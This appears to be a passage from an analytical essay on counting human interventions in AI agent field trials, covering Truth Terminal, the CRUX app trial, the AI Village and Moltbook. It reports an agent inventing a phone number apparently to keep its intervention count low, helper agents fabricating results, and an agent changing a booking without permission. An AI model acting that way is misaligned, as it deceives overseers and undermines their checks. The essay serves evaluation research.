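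The model was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model. Ayrey estimates that the training text was perhaps 500 megabytes. All of this was part of the setup, but it means that much of the account's personality came from one man's writing and a mistake he made.

Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet jokes, dates the account's first post, "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths", to 17 June 2024. Pirate Wires puts the launch in July, but the dated post is better evidence than a recollection. Ayrey identified himself as the creator in mid-July, so for about four weeks readers had no obvious person to ask how the posts were chosen.

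During a session, the model read posts from X and wrote continuations of them. A language model can continue the same text in many ways, and Ayrey selects from these continuations, or branches. He told CIP that he also finds "the salient parts" and creates further completions from there. He is therefore choosing among drafts, possibly several times within one post. In the same answer, he said the bot didn't yet fit clearly into the usual discussion of agents.

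Who published the posts is less clear. CIP's introduction describes the model as having "limited autonomy to post". But on 20 October 2024 an anonymous contributor to Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, drafted a note that described the content as "curated and posted by its human creator" (Birdwatch Archive, 2024). The note relied on press articles and a meme encyclopedia, so it deserves less weight than Ayrey's own words, and X may never have displayed it.

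Ayrey's own statements cover different acts.

| When | What Ayrey said | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | He removed a stray word from a wallet address | Editing |
| October 2024 | The model "writes all of its own tweets" and he does not "inject messaging into its prompting" | Writing and prompting |
| Undated, probably late 2024 | He selects branches | Choosing among drafts |
| 2025 | There is "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" | Veto |

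The October statement is the most likely to mislead. Even if the model wrote every post and Ayrey added nothing to its prompts, he could still have chosen each post from a dozen. A trader who read the statement quickly might well have concluded that no human was involved.

These statements are consistent with a fixed procedure, in which the model drafted posts and Ayrey selected and occasionally corrected them, but also with one that became stricter or looser over the year. The only change that can be dated, even roughly, is a filter Ayrey made between autumn 2024 and Pirate Wires' 2025 profile, after people had flooded the account with messages about cryptocurrency. According to the magazine, it reduced the model's "crypto interactions". The filter may have hidden incoming messages, which would have changed the information the model received, or blocked outgoing posts, which would have made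 it an automatic veto. A version record would need to include what the filter did and the date it was introduced.

It is unclear from the statements whether Ayrey looked at every post before it appeared. This is the most important gap, because reading every post beforehand makes a person responsible for a feed in a way that stepping in occasionally does not.

### Where the money came from

In July 2024 Marc Andreessen offered the account a grant. The model replied with a list of things it could use. According to the Daily Dot, these included a better processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for fine-tuning and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security". The reply also included a request for a stipend for its creator. Andreessen agreed and sent about 0.87 bitcoin, worth $50,000.

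The account had posted an address for the payment. A model can't make up a working bitcoin address, because somebody has to hold its secret key, so a person or a program must have supplied this one. Ayrey then confirmed that the address was real. In a post quoted by the newsletter Moneycessity's *this ai just changed investing forever*, he admitted that he "had to help the little guy trim the word 'reflections'" from the end. The edit was tiny, but the address wouldn't have worked with the extra word attached. Andreessen could no doubt have spotted the problem himself, but the edit shows that Ayrey could and did change the model's text when it mattered.

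Truth Terminal had been posting about a coming creature called "Goatseus Maximus", and in October a stranger used the name for a new cryptocurrency, GOAT, on pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a token. An X user showed the token to Truth Terminal, which promoted it. *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, an article on the crypto news site Blockworks, called this an "apparently independent choice". The word "apparently" is justified because readers could see the endorsement but not what else the model had drafted that day.

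Fans and promoters also sent tokens to the account's public wallet, hoping for a mention. Know Your Meme puts the account's gains at roughly $300,000 when GOAT's total value was $150 million. Blockworks reported over $500,000 when the total was just under $300 million. The holdings grew at nearly the same pace as the token's price, as they would have if most of the donated tokens had stayed in the wallet, so the figures can be explained without clever trading.

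Later that month Ayrey said that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, according to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*. He also said that he held 1.25 million GOAT, then worth $490,000, and had made no trades with it. This partly answers the Daily Dot's question about who was moving the money, though he may have meant only the wallet with the tokens and not the one that received the bitcoin. In January 2025 he set up a foundation through which the model could enter into contracts with help from human custodians. Ayrey has also reported that the model repeatedly offers him all its memecoin money, a transfer that a human would also have to carry out.

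| Step | The model | Ayrey | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grant | Wrote its requests and an address | Corrected the address, and may have selected the posts | Andreessen made the offer and paid |
| The token | Wrote about Goatseus Maximus | May have selected the posts | A stranger created GOAT |
| The endorsement | Wrote posts promoting GOAT | Let the posts appear, or didn't stop them | An X user showed it the token, and traders bought |
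| The holdings | Attracted attention | Controlled the wallet | Fans and promoters sent tokens |

*How a bot created a new "meme religion"* (2024), from the newsletter The Donut, called the account "the first known autonomous AI millionaire in history". *Andy Ayrey*, an entry in the crypto encyclopedia IQ.wiki, goes further and says the account produces posts "without human involvement". The same entry quotes Ayrey's summary of events, which includes a line beginning "misaligned language model persuades human".

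"Millionaire" is tolerable if it means that a wallet associated with the model held tokens priced at more than a million dollars. The price of a token depends on the latest trades, and nobody knows what a large holding would fetch until someone tries to sell it. "Autonomous" is much harder to defend. A person selected text, corrected the payment details and controlled the wallet, while strangers created the token and gave it away. (Whether earning a million dollars is a good test of an AI at all is a matter for the section on grading runs.)

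The model still deserves some credit. Thousands of strangers found it funny, which its creator couldn't have forced, and its jokes about Goatseus Maximus gave the token its name. What happened would have been remarkable in 2024 even if nobody had called the model autonomous. A fair description is that a language model wrote posts, its creator chose some of them, and the chosen posts amused people enough that they sent the model tokens.

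Ayrey decided which posts appeared and also owned GOAT, a token whose price responded to them, so he had a financial interest in each decision. He disclosed the holding and promised not to sell before publishing a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement. This helps, but readers can't check whether the interest affected his choices without seeing the posts he turned down. The "by whom" field of an intervention log should record such financial interests.

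### The typo of 20 October

On 20 October 2024 Truth Terminal posted about "grouops of meditating monks". Followers took the misspelling as a sign that a person was typing. One wrote that he had never seen an AI make a typo. The price of the GOAT token fell by nearly 60 per cent to $0.21 by the next day, then recovered to $0.39. Ayrey made no trades, but the value of his 1.25 million tokens fell from over $600,000 to about $260,000 at the lowest price.

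The Defiant blames the fall on the typo. That is plausible, although tokens like this one can lose half their value for less.

Ayrey replied that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it starts to imitate what it has read in that session. This fits how language models work, since they learn from text with plenty of misspellings and tend to match the style of the text they are given. It also fits the model's training, which drew on text from a deliberately informal man.

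A typo is weak evidence that a human typed the post. If one in 20 human-typed posts contains a misspelling, and one in 50 of the model's posts does, then a single misspelling multiplies the odds of a human typist by 2.5. A reader who had put the chance at 10 per cent should raise it to about 22 per cent. These rates are invented, but the followers who were suddenly certain would have needed far more extreme ones to justify their certainty. Manual posting remains unproven, and Ayrey has denied it. The raw drafts from that session, with their times, would be much better evidence than the spelling.

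The followers were being reasonable, because a person had posed as a bot before. Horse_ebooks was a Twitter account that seemed to be a broken spam program advertising electronic books. It posted odd fragments of text, which a large audience loved as accidental poetry. Many admired the posts because they thought nobody had meant them. In 2013 the audience learned that an artist, Jacob Bakkila, had been posting by hand for about two years.

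Bakkila's followers thought a machine was writing his posts, and Ayrey's could not be sure that one was writing Truth Terminal's. A short, strange post looks much the same whether a machine wrote it, a person wrote it, or a person picked it from fifty that a machine wrote. Ayrey denied that a person wrote Truth Terminal's posts, but his own account of selecting branches suggests that a person often did something like picking them.

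### What an unpublished rejection rate hides

The data scientist Max Woolf judged 30 to 40 per cent of one model's tweets usable, against 5 to 10 per cent for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Readers can't see this difference in quality if an operator posts only the usable tweets.

The table shows the average work behind 100 published tweets, assuming the operator reads drafts one at a time and spends ten seconds on each.

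| | GPT-2 | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable share | 5 to 10% | 30 to 40% |
| Drafts read | 1,000 to 2,000 | 250 to 333 |
| Drafts rejected | 900 to 1,900 | 150 to 233 |
| Reading time | 2.8 to 5.6 hours | 42 to 56 minutes |

A reader sees 100 good tweets either way, but with GPT-2 most of the judgement about which tweets are good comes from a person who has spent half a working day choosing them.

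Posting frequency could reveal which model is weaker, but only if the operator limits the number of drafts. A batch of ten GPT-2 tweets has a 40 to 65 per cent chance of containing at least one usable tweet, compared with at least 97 per cent for the other model. An operator who reads one batch a day would therefore skip many days with GPT-2 and hardly any with the other model. By reading 60 drafts a day, the operator could post daily with either.

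Ayrey gives no rejection rate in any of the statements above, so we can't tell from Truth Terminal's fame whether its model wrote something worth posting nearly every time or one time in a hundred.

A rejection rate alone could also mislead. An operator who always generates ten drafts and posts the best one will reject 90 per cent of them even if all ten are excellent. To learn how good the model is, the operator would have to judge whether each draft in a random sample is usable, separately from choosing what to post. Judging a hundred drafts would take about a quarter of an hour at the speed assumed above. Ideally, someone other than the operator would judge them, since "usable" depends on taste.

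The reasons for rejection also matter, because dropping dull posts makes a model look wittier than it is, while dropping cruel or dangerous ones makes it look better behaved. Ayrey was speaking at least partly about cruel or dangerous posts when he said that the things he doesn't let Truth Terminal tweet made him want to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma. Withholding such posts may well be responsible, but a researcher studying the public feed to learn what a badly trained model does with an audience would miss the most relevant examples. An operator could publish the number of posts withheld for this reason without publishing the posts.

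Some bad posts evidently got through. Truth Terminal once promoted a token after another account threatened to throw it into a bathtub with a microwave. Either Ayrey approved that post, or he wasn't approving every post at the time and the model had more freedom than his remark about branches suggests. The date of the post and the approval rule in force then would show which is true.

### The AI Village's gate for outreach

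According to Binksmith, the AI Village uses approval more narrowly, for messages to people who haven't written to the agents first. The agents need permission for any such message, however good it is. The hundreds of unwanted thank-you emails in December 2025 show why the team might want this rule.

Most of what the agents do remains visible under this rule, because their chat is public even when a message to a stranger isn't sent. With Truth Terminal, the public mainly saw the output selected for publication.

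The two arrangements probably also distort results in opposite directions. Ayrey's selection probably made Truth Terminal's posts more interesting on average. Requiring approval for outreach mostly worsens the agents' results, since each refusal removes a possible donor, guest or customer.

The gate could help them too, if the approver explains refusals. An approver who says "No, this looks like spam because you don't say who you are" blocks that email and also gives a hint that will improve later ones, including those the approver never has to refuse.

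An agent may also stop asking for permission if it expects a refusal or finds the request form tedious, and turn to work that doesn't need permission, such as writing another document. The log would then contain few refusals, even though the gate had greatly changed the agent's behavior. Comparing the weekly number of requests with a period before the gate existed would give some idea of this effect.

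### Inferring human influence from posting times

When operators publish no log, researchers can try to infer human involvement from the outside. The most ambitious attempt so far concerns Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Agents there appeared to found a religion and write manifestos against humanity, but people could easily have written such posts, since anyone with the right access key could post as an agent.

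*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were involved. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the scaffold also used in the CRUX app trial. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, and a person who tells it to post immediately will disturb that rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. A value of 0 means the gaps are perfectly even. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

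Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell into the autonomous group, 54.8 per cent into the human-influenced group, and the rest in between. Li also looked for the earliest examples of six themes that had attracted wide attention, such as the religion and the claims of consciousness, and traced none to a clearly autonomous agent.

The method can fail to recognize an agent as autonomous if the agent sometimes wakes up and decides not to post. If an agent posts on a fraction q of its wakings, at random, the coefficient is √(1 − q). An agent that posts on half its wakings would therefore score 0.71 without any human help. To count as autonomous, an agent would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wakings. Site outages could distort the score even more. An agent with 30 gaps of exactly four hours and a single gap of 48 hours would score about 1.4, well into the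 human-influenced range. Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during the study, which could have inflated scores substantially if the calculation included that gap.

Li uses the same outage to check the method. The outage is the main evidence that irregular timing reflects human influence, because timing had no significant association with promotional content or with the characteristics of the agents' owners. But Li gives two incompatible accounts of what happened when the site came back. In one, the human-influenced agents returned first because every agent needed a person to log it in again. In the other, the autonomous agents returned first because they didn't need that help.

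Two later papers show that irregular posting can be thoroughly automated. One, *Form Without Function* (2026), classed as irregular 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting near the end of its data. Their typical gap between actions was under four minutes, and the busiest had acted 58,995 times with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, faster than a person can type. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because these figures include comments and Li counted only posts.

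*Autoreflection* (2026) likewise treats speed as a sign of automation. It describes the agent eudaemon_0, which wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, 19 per cent of them less than a second after the one before. Moltbook briefly suspended the agent for failing a test meant to prove it was an AI.

An automated account is also not necessarily autonomous. A person can write a script that posts the same advertisement a thousand times, and the timing will look inhuman even though a person wrote the words. Curation is even harder to detect from timing. If an operator read 60 drafts, approved six and had a program post one every four hours, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts would be zero, and the account would rank among the most autonomous on the site by Li's measure.

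## Counting interventions: what to include and what to divide by

When an operator publishes nothing about human help, outsiders have to guess from clues such as posting times. A count of interventions would tell them more, but the number depends on which human acts the operator includes and what it divides the total by. The agent that published an iPhone app in the first CRUX trial needed one intervention by one count and five by another. An operator could report those five as five per app or, more flatteringly, as one every two days.

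### One app and five interventions

Kapoor and colleagues report in their abstract that the agent needed "only a single avoidable manual intervention". They give the full count of five in a footnote to their blog post about the trial. They attribute four to Apple's requirements or flaws in their own setup, and only one to the agent.

The table lists all five. The third column is based on the team's judgement of whether the agent fell short. The last column shows whether the run would have stopped if nobody had been there to help.

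| What a person did | Cause | Held against the agent? | Would the run have stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled a two-factor login dialog | Apple blocks software from clicking on such dialogs | No | Yes |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | Apple's requirements or the trial's setup | No | Yes |
| Restarted OpenClaw after a crash | Infrastructure | No | Yes |
| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy | No | Yes, at a point known in advance |
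| Suggested reusing login details the agent already had | The agent lost track of them | Yes | Possibly |

The second row is uncertain. The paper names only three causes for the four interventions that the team doesn't blame on the agent, and the login appears only in the blog post's footnote. It could be the same event as the last row, because the missing details were for the same account. But the order of events suggests there were probably two requests. According to the paper, the agent had already asked for credentials when it came to Apple's review form, which it filled in during the first 45 minutes. The lost login details interrupted its monitoring of Apple's decision, which began only after that. Someone could check this in the logs, which the team has released, but it would be clear already if the team had listed the five interventions with their times, as it recommends others do.

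Neither number includes the eight person-hours of setup or the two dry runs, which exposed several faults that the team fixed before the start. The paper doesn't give the number of faults or the time spent fixing them. A fault fixed in rehearsal isn't counted as an intervention, so a team that rehearses more will tend to report a lower count. Rehearsing is still a good idea, and Kapoor and colleagues recommend it, but "five interventions, after two dry runs and eight person-hours of setup" is a fairer summary than "one" or "five" alone.

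How much the setup matters depends on how many apps the system will be used to publish. Kapoor and colleagues worry that spammers could use agents to flood app stores, and a spammer would need to set up the system only once. Spread over 1,000 apps, eight hours of setup comes to about 29 seconds per app, but the release approval would recur with every app. A spammer, or someone at Apple trying to stop one, would therefore want to know which of the five interventions recur, and the total doesn't show that. For a developer with a single app, the setup takes longer than the interventions, which would add up to less than an hour even if each took ten minutes.

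### Why allow help at all

Kapoor and colleagues propose that evaluators specify what human help they allow, and how much, and release the agent's logs with a record of each intervention. They surveyed ten earlier trials and found that almost every one lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs or a joint account of cost and capability.

Fixing the rules in advance is important because almost any obstacle can look incidental once the agent is stuck on it. The CRUX team told its agent beforehand that it could hand over CAPTCHAs, but decided only afterwards that the crash was an infrastructure problem. That decision seems right, though a rule written before the run would have been more convincing.

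The team's second trial, in which agents tried to write publishable AI research papers, had a stricter rule. Kirgis and colleagues gave no guidance specific to either research question, and they changed the scaffold only in ways that would suit machine-learning research in general. Outsiders can check this rule by reading an intervention and asking whether it would make sense for a different paper. But the rule still allows general advice that would fix a particular paper's faults. One expert reviewer complained that an agent had tested its method almost entirely on artificial data. The advice "use real datasets" would suit most machine-learning papers, so the rule would have allowed it, even though it would have told the agent how to fix one of its worst faults. As far as the published account shows, nobody gave such advice.

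The case for allowing help depends on the purpose of these trials, which for Kapoor and colleagues is to find out the most that agents can do under favourable conditions. They want to know this because an ability that needs a lot of support today may soon be cheap and common, and companies and governments need time to prepare. An agent that can build and submit an app but can't click on one of Apple's security dialogs would score zero without help. That score would be a poor guide to future abilities, because one person could deal with the dialog in a few seconds.

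Help such as extra time makes a failure more informative and a success less so. In the research trial, the agents had 120 hours and then received another 24 because the team wanted to see their best work. The papers' original authors still rejected both results. Without the extension, a sceptic could have blamed the failures on the deadline. If the results had been accepted, readers would not have known whether the agents needed the extra time.

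For someone who wants to leave an agent running over a long weekend, whether people can predict the need for help matters more than who caused it. Every unplanned stop should count, including a crash that isn't the agent's fault, because it still stops the work. A release approval matters less because a person can schedule it. During this kind of trial, people should also step in only if the agent is harming someone, and they should record when it first needed help.

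The two questions call for different statistics. Suppose an agent has a 60 per cent chance of completing a task on each attempt and gets five attempts. The chance of at least one success, which is relevant to whether the agent can do the task at all, is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 per cent. The chance that all five succeed, which is relevant to whether anyone should rely on the agent, is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. A single trial in which people helped is weak evidence of reliability. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, and suggest reporting success rates over many attempts where that is affordable.

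A team that refuses to intervene still has to read the logs to learn why runs failed, or it will blame the agent for errors in the test. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined a simulated airline help desk that scored agents only on pass or fail. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the scores to understate by nearly 50 per cent how often leading agents passed all five attempts.

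### What one intervention can contain

In the research trial, Kirgis and colleagues count three interventions across two runs. Both agents received the deadline extension and the request for clearer prose, so three is the number of kinds of intervention, and the number of separate acts was probably five or six.

The scaffold repair also continued to take effect after the person had finished. OpenClaw sessions crashed because the software conflicted with the digital signatures that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning. The team's fix automatically restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its files. According to Kirgis and colleagues, this happened 14 times in one run and five times in the other. If a person had restarted each session by hand, the same help would have counted as 19 interventions. The researchers doubt that the restarts affected the result, because the two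 runs produced papers of similar quality despite the large difference in restarts.

The same difference appears in how people deal with agents that stop early. PostTrainBench is a test in which agents train small language models against a deadline. Kirgis and colleagues quote a note on its results page that GPT-5.5 "was manually prompted to continue each time it stopped before the time budget expired". When they repeated one of their own experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they used a software loop to keep the agent going. The loop checked whether any time or money remained, had another copy of the model review the draft and sent the agent back to work. Manual prompting adds an intervention to the count every time the agent stops, whereas the loop adds none. Since both agents stopped early, comparing their intervention counts would mostly measure how much the operators had automated.

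Automation is a legitimate way to reduce human work, and an operator who uses it deserves the lower count. But the record should also give the number of automatic rescues. Otherwise, readers could easily mistake an agent that software restarts every few hours for one that never stops.

Counting steps as well as interventions solves part of the problem. *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension that lets a person and an agent take turns on a website. The agent shows its next step for up to five seconds and then carries it out unless the person objects. The person can pause the agent, do some steps by hand and let it resume. Everything between pausing the agent and resuming it counts as one intervention, however many steps that includes.

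Three of the authors tried this on 27 tasks with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives their results, and its last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed by the agent alone | 48% | 4% |
| Tasks completed with a person | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Human steps per task | 1.14 | 4.15 |
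| All steps per task | 7.50 | 8.92 |
| Human share of steps | 15% | 47% |
| Human steps per intervention | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Llama needed about 58 per cent more help than GPT-4o when measured by interventions, but more than three and a half times as much when measured by human steps. The gap is wider in steps because people did much more of the work each time they took over from Llama. People also took the final step in nearly all of Llama's tasks. Llama took it in only 5 per cent, against 52 per cent for GPT-4o. The models are old and the people knew the system well, so the exact figures matter less than how much the two measures can differ.

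The human share of steps has its own weakness because it counts all steps equally, whether scrolling down a page or choosing which of two flights to book. It also leaves out the attention people give to the agent's steps. When CowPilot used GPT-4o, people took 15 per cent of the actions, but they also monitored every step the agent proposed and had five seconds to stop it.

A higher human share isn't always a sign of a worse agent, either. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with one airline task run at three settings. When the agent worked alone, it booked the wrong cabin and changed the reservation without permission. When it worked with a person as an equal partner, it asked for the missing details, got permission and succeeded. When the person took the lead, it succeeded again, but took 50 per cent more turns. The first run had the lowest human share and the worst result. The third had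 more human involvement than the second but did no better on anything the benchmark measured.

Another possible measure is the ratio of mandatory human gates to consequential decisions:

gate ratio = (consequential decisions that need a person's approval) / (all consequential decisions)

The share of consequential decisions that need human approval describes how much authority the operator has given the agent, and anyone who knows the approval rules can calculate it before the run begins. In the second phase of Project Vend, the ratio for purchases was 1 because a person checked each one. For the iPhone app, one reasonable list of consequential decisions would be publishing a privacy policy, giving Apple contact details, submitting the app and releasing it. Only the release needed approval, so the ratio would be 0.25.

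Someone else might add the choice of app or the wording of the store listing to the list, and get a lower ratio. The ratio also doesn't show whether the people at the gates ever refused. It is mainly useful for explaining a low intervention count. An agent with few gates may go a long time without human contact because it needs no help, or because nobody has arranged to see its mistakes. For example, the contact details on the list had no gate, and the agent gave Apple an invented phone number.

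### What to divide by

A shop that runs for a year will probably need more interventions than an app that takes ten days, so comparing two trials requires a rate. The table shows the CRUX counts under different denominators.

| Divide by | Amount in the trial | All five interventions | The one held against the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps published | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Days | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Hours | about 240 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
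| Times the scaffold woke the agent | about 2,880 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

Most of the hours were spent waiting for Apple's decision, since the agent submitted the app after about 45 minutes. Apple's backlog made the agent look more autonomous by lowering the hourly rate of interventions. If Apple had decided after one day and the same five interventions had occurred, the rate would have been ten times higher for the same work.

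Dividing by the time the agent spent working would be better, but that requires the time of each intervention, which the published accounts don't give. For illustration, if two of the five interventions fell within the first 45 minutes, the rate during that period would be about 2.7 an hour.

The rate in the last row of the table depends on how often the scaffold wakes the agent. The team set it to wake the agent every five minutes to check for news, while OpenClaw's default is every 30 minutes. The default would have produced about 480 wakings and a rate per waking six times higher. Rates per action or per model call have the same problem, since an agent that does the same job in more steps gets a better score.

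Dividing interventions by money spent is no more reliable. The trial cost about $1,000 in model fees, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Partway through the wait, the agent began handing the checks to smaller helper agents, which cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3. The agent made this improvement without being asked. But in a count of interventions per dollar, any intervention after the change would have counted nearly twelve times as much as one before it.

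The AI Village runs several agents at once, so its intervention rate depends on whether the divisor is hours or agent-hours. For June 2026, Binksmith estimates one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, or 0.05 to 0.2 an hour. With 15 agents, the week contains 300 agent-hours, and the rate falls to between 0.003 and 0.013 per agent-hour. Adding idle agents would lower it further.

Whether to divide by the number of agents depends on whom the help reached. A message in the group chat redirects everyone who reads it, so each of the 15 agents received help at the full rate of 0.05 to 0.2 an hour, and dividing by 15 understates that rate. Repairing one agent's computer directly helps only that agent, so a rate per agent-hour makes sense for such repairs. A trial with several agents should therefore count the two kinds of help separately.

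Changes in running hours also affect the hourly rate. By July the Village was running eight hours a day, or 40 hours over five weekdays. If the operators kept sending one to four messages a week, the rate halved without any change in how they or the agents behaved.

Which trial needed less help depends on whether interventions are counted per hour or per task. The CRUX agent needed 0.02 interventions per hour, compared with 0.05 to 0.2 for the Village. Per task, it needed five, compared with one to four for the Village if a week's goal counts as one task. Neither comparison is fair, because the Village figure covers only steering messages and omits restarts, approvals and repairs. Only one of the five CRUX interventions was clearly advice to the agent. Counting only that one, CRUX had one message per task to the Village's one to four, and the two trials look rather similar.

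Small counts are also imprecise. If interventions occur at random, with an average of three per run, the chance of a run with none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A single run without interventions is therefore only just consistent with an agent that averages three. Few field trials can include enough runs to estimate the rate precisely, so small differences between rates are weak evidence of a real difference.

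For most trials it seems best to publish the raw count of each kind of intervention, the running hours, the working hours, the number of agents and the number of tasks, so that readers can calculate the rate that suits their question. If an operator wants a single headline rate, the denominator should be the number of occasions on which the agent could go wrong, such as orders for a shop or submissions for an app developer. An hour spent waiting for Apple to review an app offers few such occasions. Counts don't measure how much help each intervention gave, and one well-chosen hint can help more than twenty words of encouragement.

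### The incentive not to ask

Kapoor and colleagues counted manual interventions and wrote, "The lower this number, the better the agent performs." They told the agent they would judge it on how often it needed unnecessary human input. When the agent had to enter a phone number on Apple's review form, it made up a plausible one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking the team, and Apple still approved the app.

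This case shows a problem with scoring agents by their interventions. The agent invented a number it had no way of knowing, although a person could have supplied it in a few seconds. Asking would have shown good judgement but might have raised the intervention count, while inventing the number left the count unchanged. The one request counted against the agent came later, when it asked for login details it already had.

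Penalizing requests for help can give an agent an incentive to make up answers. Suppose success is worth 1 point, each request for help deducts 0.05, and a made-up answer has a 98 per cent chance of getting past the reviewer. Asking then yields 0.95 points and inventing yields 0.98 on average, so an agent that only maximized its score would invent the answer. Asking scores higher only if the penalty is smaller than the chance that the invention fails, so the incentive to invent is greatest for facts that nobody checks.

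Kapoor and colleagues say it is hard to be sure whether the CRUX agent reasoned like this, but they suggest its knowledge of the evaluation as one possible reason it made up a phone number. The agent had asked for credentials before it reached the form, so the count didn't stop all its requests. Language models also learn from many documents in which a made-up phone number fills a gap, so the agent may have entered one because of that training. With one case and no comparison run, both explanations remain open. A simple test would be to give an agent the same form many times, with and without the warning about unnecessary requests, and record how often it asks.

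The warning in this one trial was also part of the agent's instructions, so it affected that run at most and taught the agent nothing. The larger worry is that if developers come to compete on intervention counts, they may train their models to keep the counts low. Kapoor and colleagues observe that whatever is precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and a count of interventions is very precise. The count would fall whether a model trained this way learned to be capable or learned to stop asking for help.

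Operators face a similar temptation to classify interventions as unavoidable when the headline figure counts only avoidable ones. This is a good reason to publish the full count and the logs alongside that figure, as the CRUX team did.

The most obvious reply to the objection is to exempt justified requests. The CRUX team tried this by telling the agent that it could delegate tasks such as CAPTCHAs, because the team feared that the agent would otherwise avoid asking even when it should. The phone number case suggests that a few examples may not be enough. A general rule might work better, for instance that the agent may always ask for facts about the people responsible for the app and for anything that needs their consent. But agents could then waste people's time by asking about everything to be safe, so someone would have to judge afterwards which requests were reasonable. Wu and colleagues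 rightly include "request justification" among their measures of how well an agent collaborates.

Another reply is to penalise inventions more heavily than requests. In the calculation above, asking becomes the better choice once the expected penalty for inventing exceeds 0.03 points. A penalty slightly above 0.03 is enough if the reviewers catch every invention, but if they catch one in ten, it has to be above 0.3, or six times the penalty for a request. This approach therefore needs better detection than the CRUX team achieved. The team missed the invented phone number during the run and acknowledges that its review of the logs may have missed other things.

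Kapoor and colleagues suggest having a second AI agent watch the first in real time and flag anything odd. Their research trial is somewhat encouraging. The main agent was told to double-check its helper agents' work, and it caught all five cases that Kirgis and colleagues found of a helper making up or misrepresenting results. However, the researchers may have missed other cases, and a result is easier to check than a phone number because the data behind it are available. A watcher could at least notice that no one had ever given the agent a phone number.

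An operator could also keep the count secret from the agent. The CRUX team considered hiding the whole evaluation but decided against it, partly because capable models increasingly recognise tests, and partly because future agents might read about the project online. Secrecy would also have prevented the team from telling the agent which requests would not be counted.

The last option is to publish the number of interventions as a description of what happened, not as a score, and to judge the agent on whether it asked for help at the right times. That takes two more figures. One is the share of the agent's requests that were necessary, which will be low if it asks constantly. The other is the share of occasions requiring human help on which it asked, which will be low if it never asks. A person has to read the logs to produce either figure, and has to look for requests that the agent should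 have made but didn't. Crashes need their own category, because an agent that has stopped running can't ask for help.

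## Grading runs by degree of autonomy

When a report gives only a count of interventions, readers have to decide whether the run counts as autonomous. An evaluator can settle this by setting a task and a pass mark. The best-known proposal of this kind came in 2023 from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, who suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million.

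### The million-dollar test

Suleyman called this the "modern Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, proposed in 1950, a judge holds text conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), Suleyman's version requires the AI to think of an original product, plan an online business, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. He expected an AI to pass within two years.

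Fortune's article doesn't mention human help, but Suleyman did that September, in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. He said his forecast was for an AI with "minor human oversight". It could invent the product, write the messages and negotiate the price, but a person would have to register the company and manage the bank account. He also expected "a bunch of things that wouldn't be done completely autonomously", but didn't list them.

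Even managing the bank account is ambiguous, since it could mean entering payments the AI has already decided on or refusing ones that look foolish. One refusal could save most of the $100,000, much as a human check kept Andon Labs from buying MacBooks to resell at $5 each. Suleyman also didn't say in the interview whether a person may give advice or restart crashed software, or how many attempts an operator may make.

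Luna, the agent that manages Andon Labs' store, started with the same sum, and humans helped it with the lease, staff and schedule. If Luna ever reached $1 million, people could disagree about whether this help was minor enough to say that an AI had passed, and Suleyman's description wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

Reaching a million dollars is a poor measure of an agent's ability. Truth Terminal's wallet held tokens priced at more than that because strangers gave it tokens and traders pushed up the price. It would still fail Suleyman's test, since it had no product, manufacturer or listing. These requirements do more than the sum of money to make his proposal a test of ability. Missing the target is also weak evidence of inability, as few competent people could multiply their money tenfold in a couple of months, the period the interviewer mentioned. And if enough operators let their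 agents gamble with the money, one of them will probably reach the million by luck.

### The argument for grades

The argument for grading runs, instead of passing or failing them, has three premises:

1. Field trials nearly always involve human help.
2. A pass mark therefore needs a line between allowed and forbidden help.
3. Wherever the line is, very different runs will fall on the same side of it.

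If all three are true, a grade can keep information that "pass" and "fail" throw away.

There is good evidence that agents receive human help in trials involving shops and app stores, but the evidence is weaker for simpler work. Claude Opus 4.5's blog in the AI Village, for example, apparently gained its subscribers without human help. Better models will presumably need less advice and fewer rescues. But however capable the agent, Apple would still want a human to approve an app's release, and a bank would still want a person to be responsible for the account.

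A useful pass mark has to allow some human help, but not all. Under a ban on all help, the CRUX agent would have failed because of Apple's rules, which have nothing to do with its ability. Allowing all help would test the whole team, since an agent with enough help can pass almost anything.

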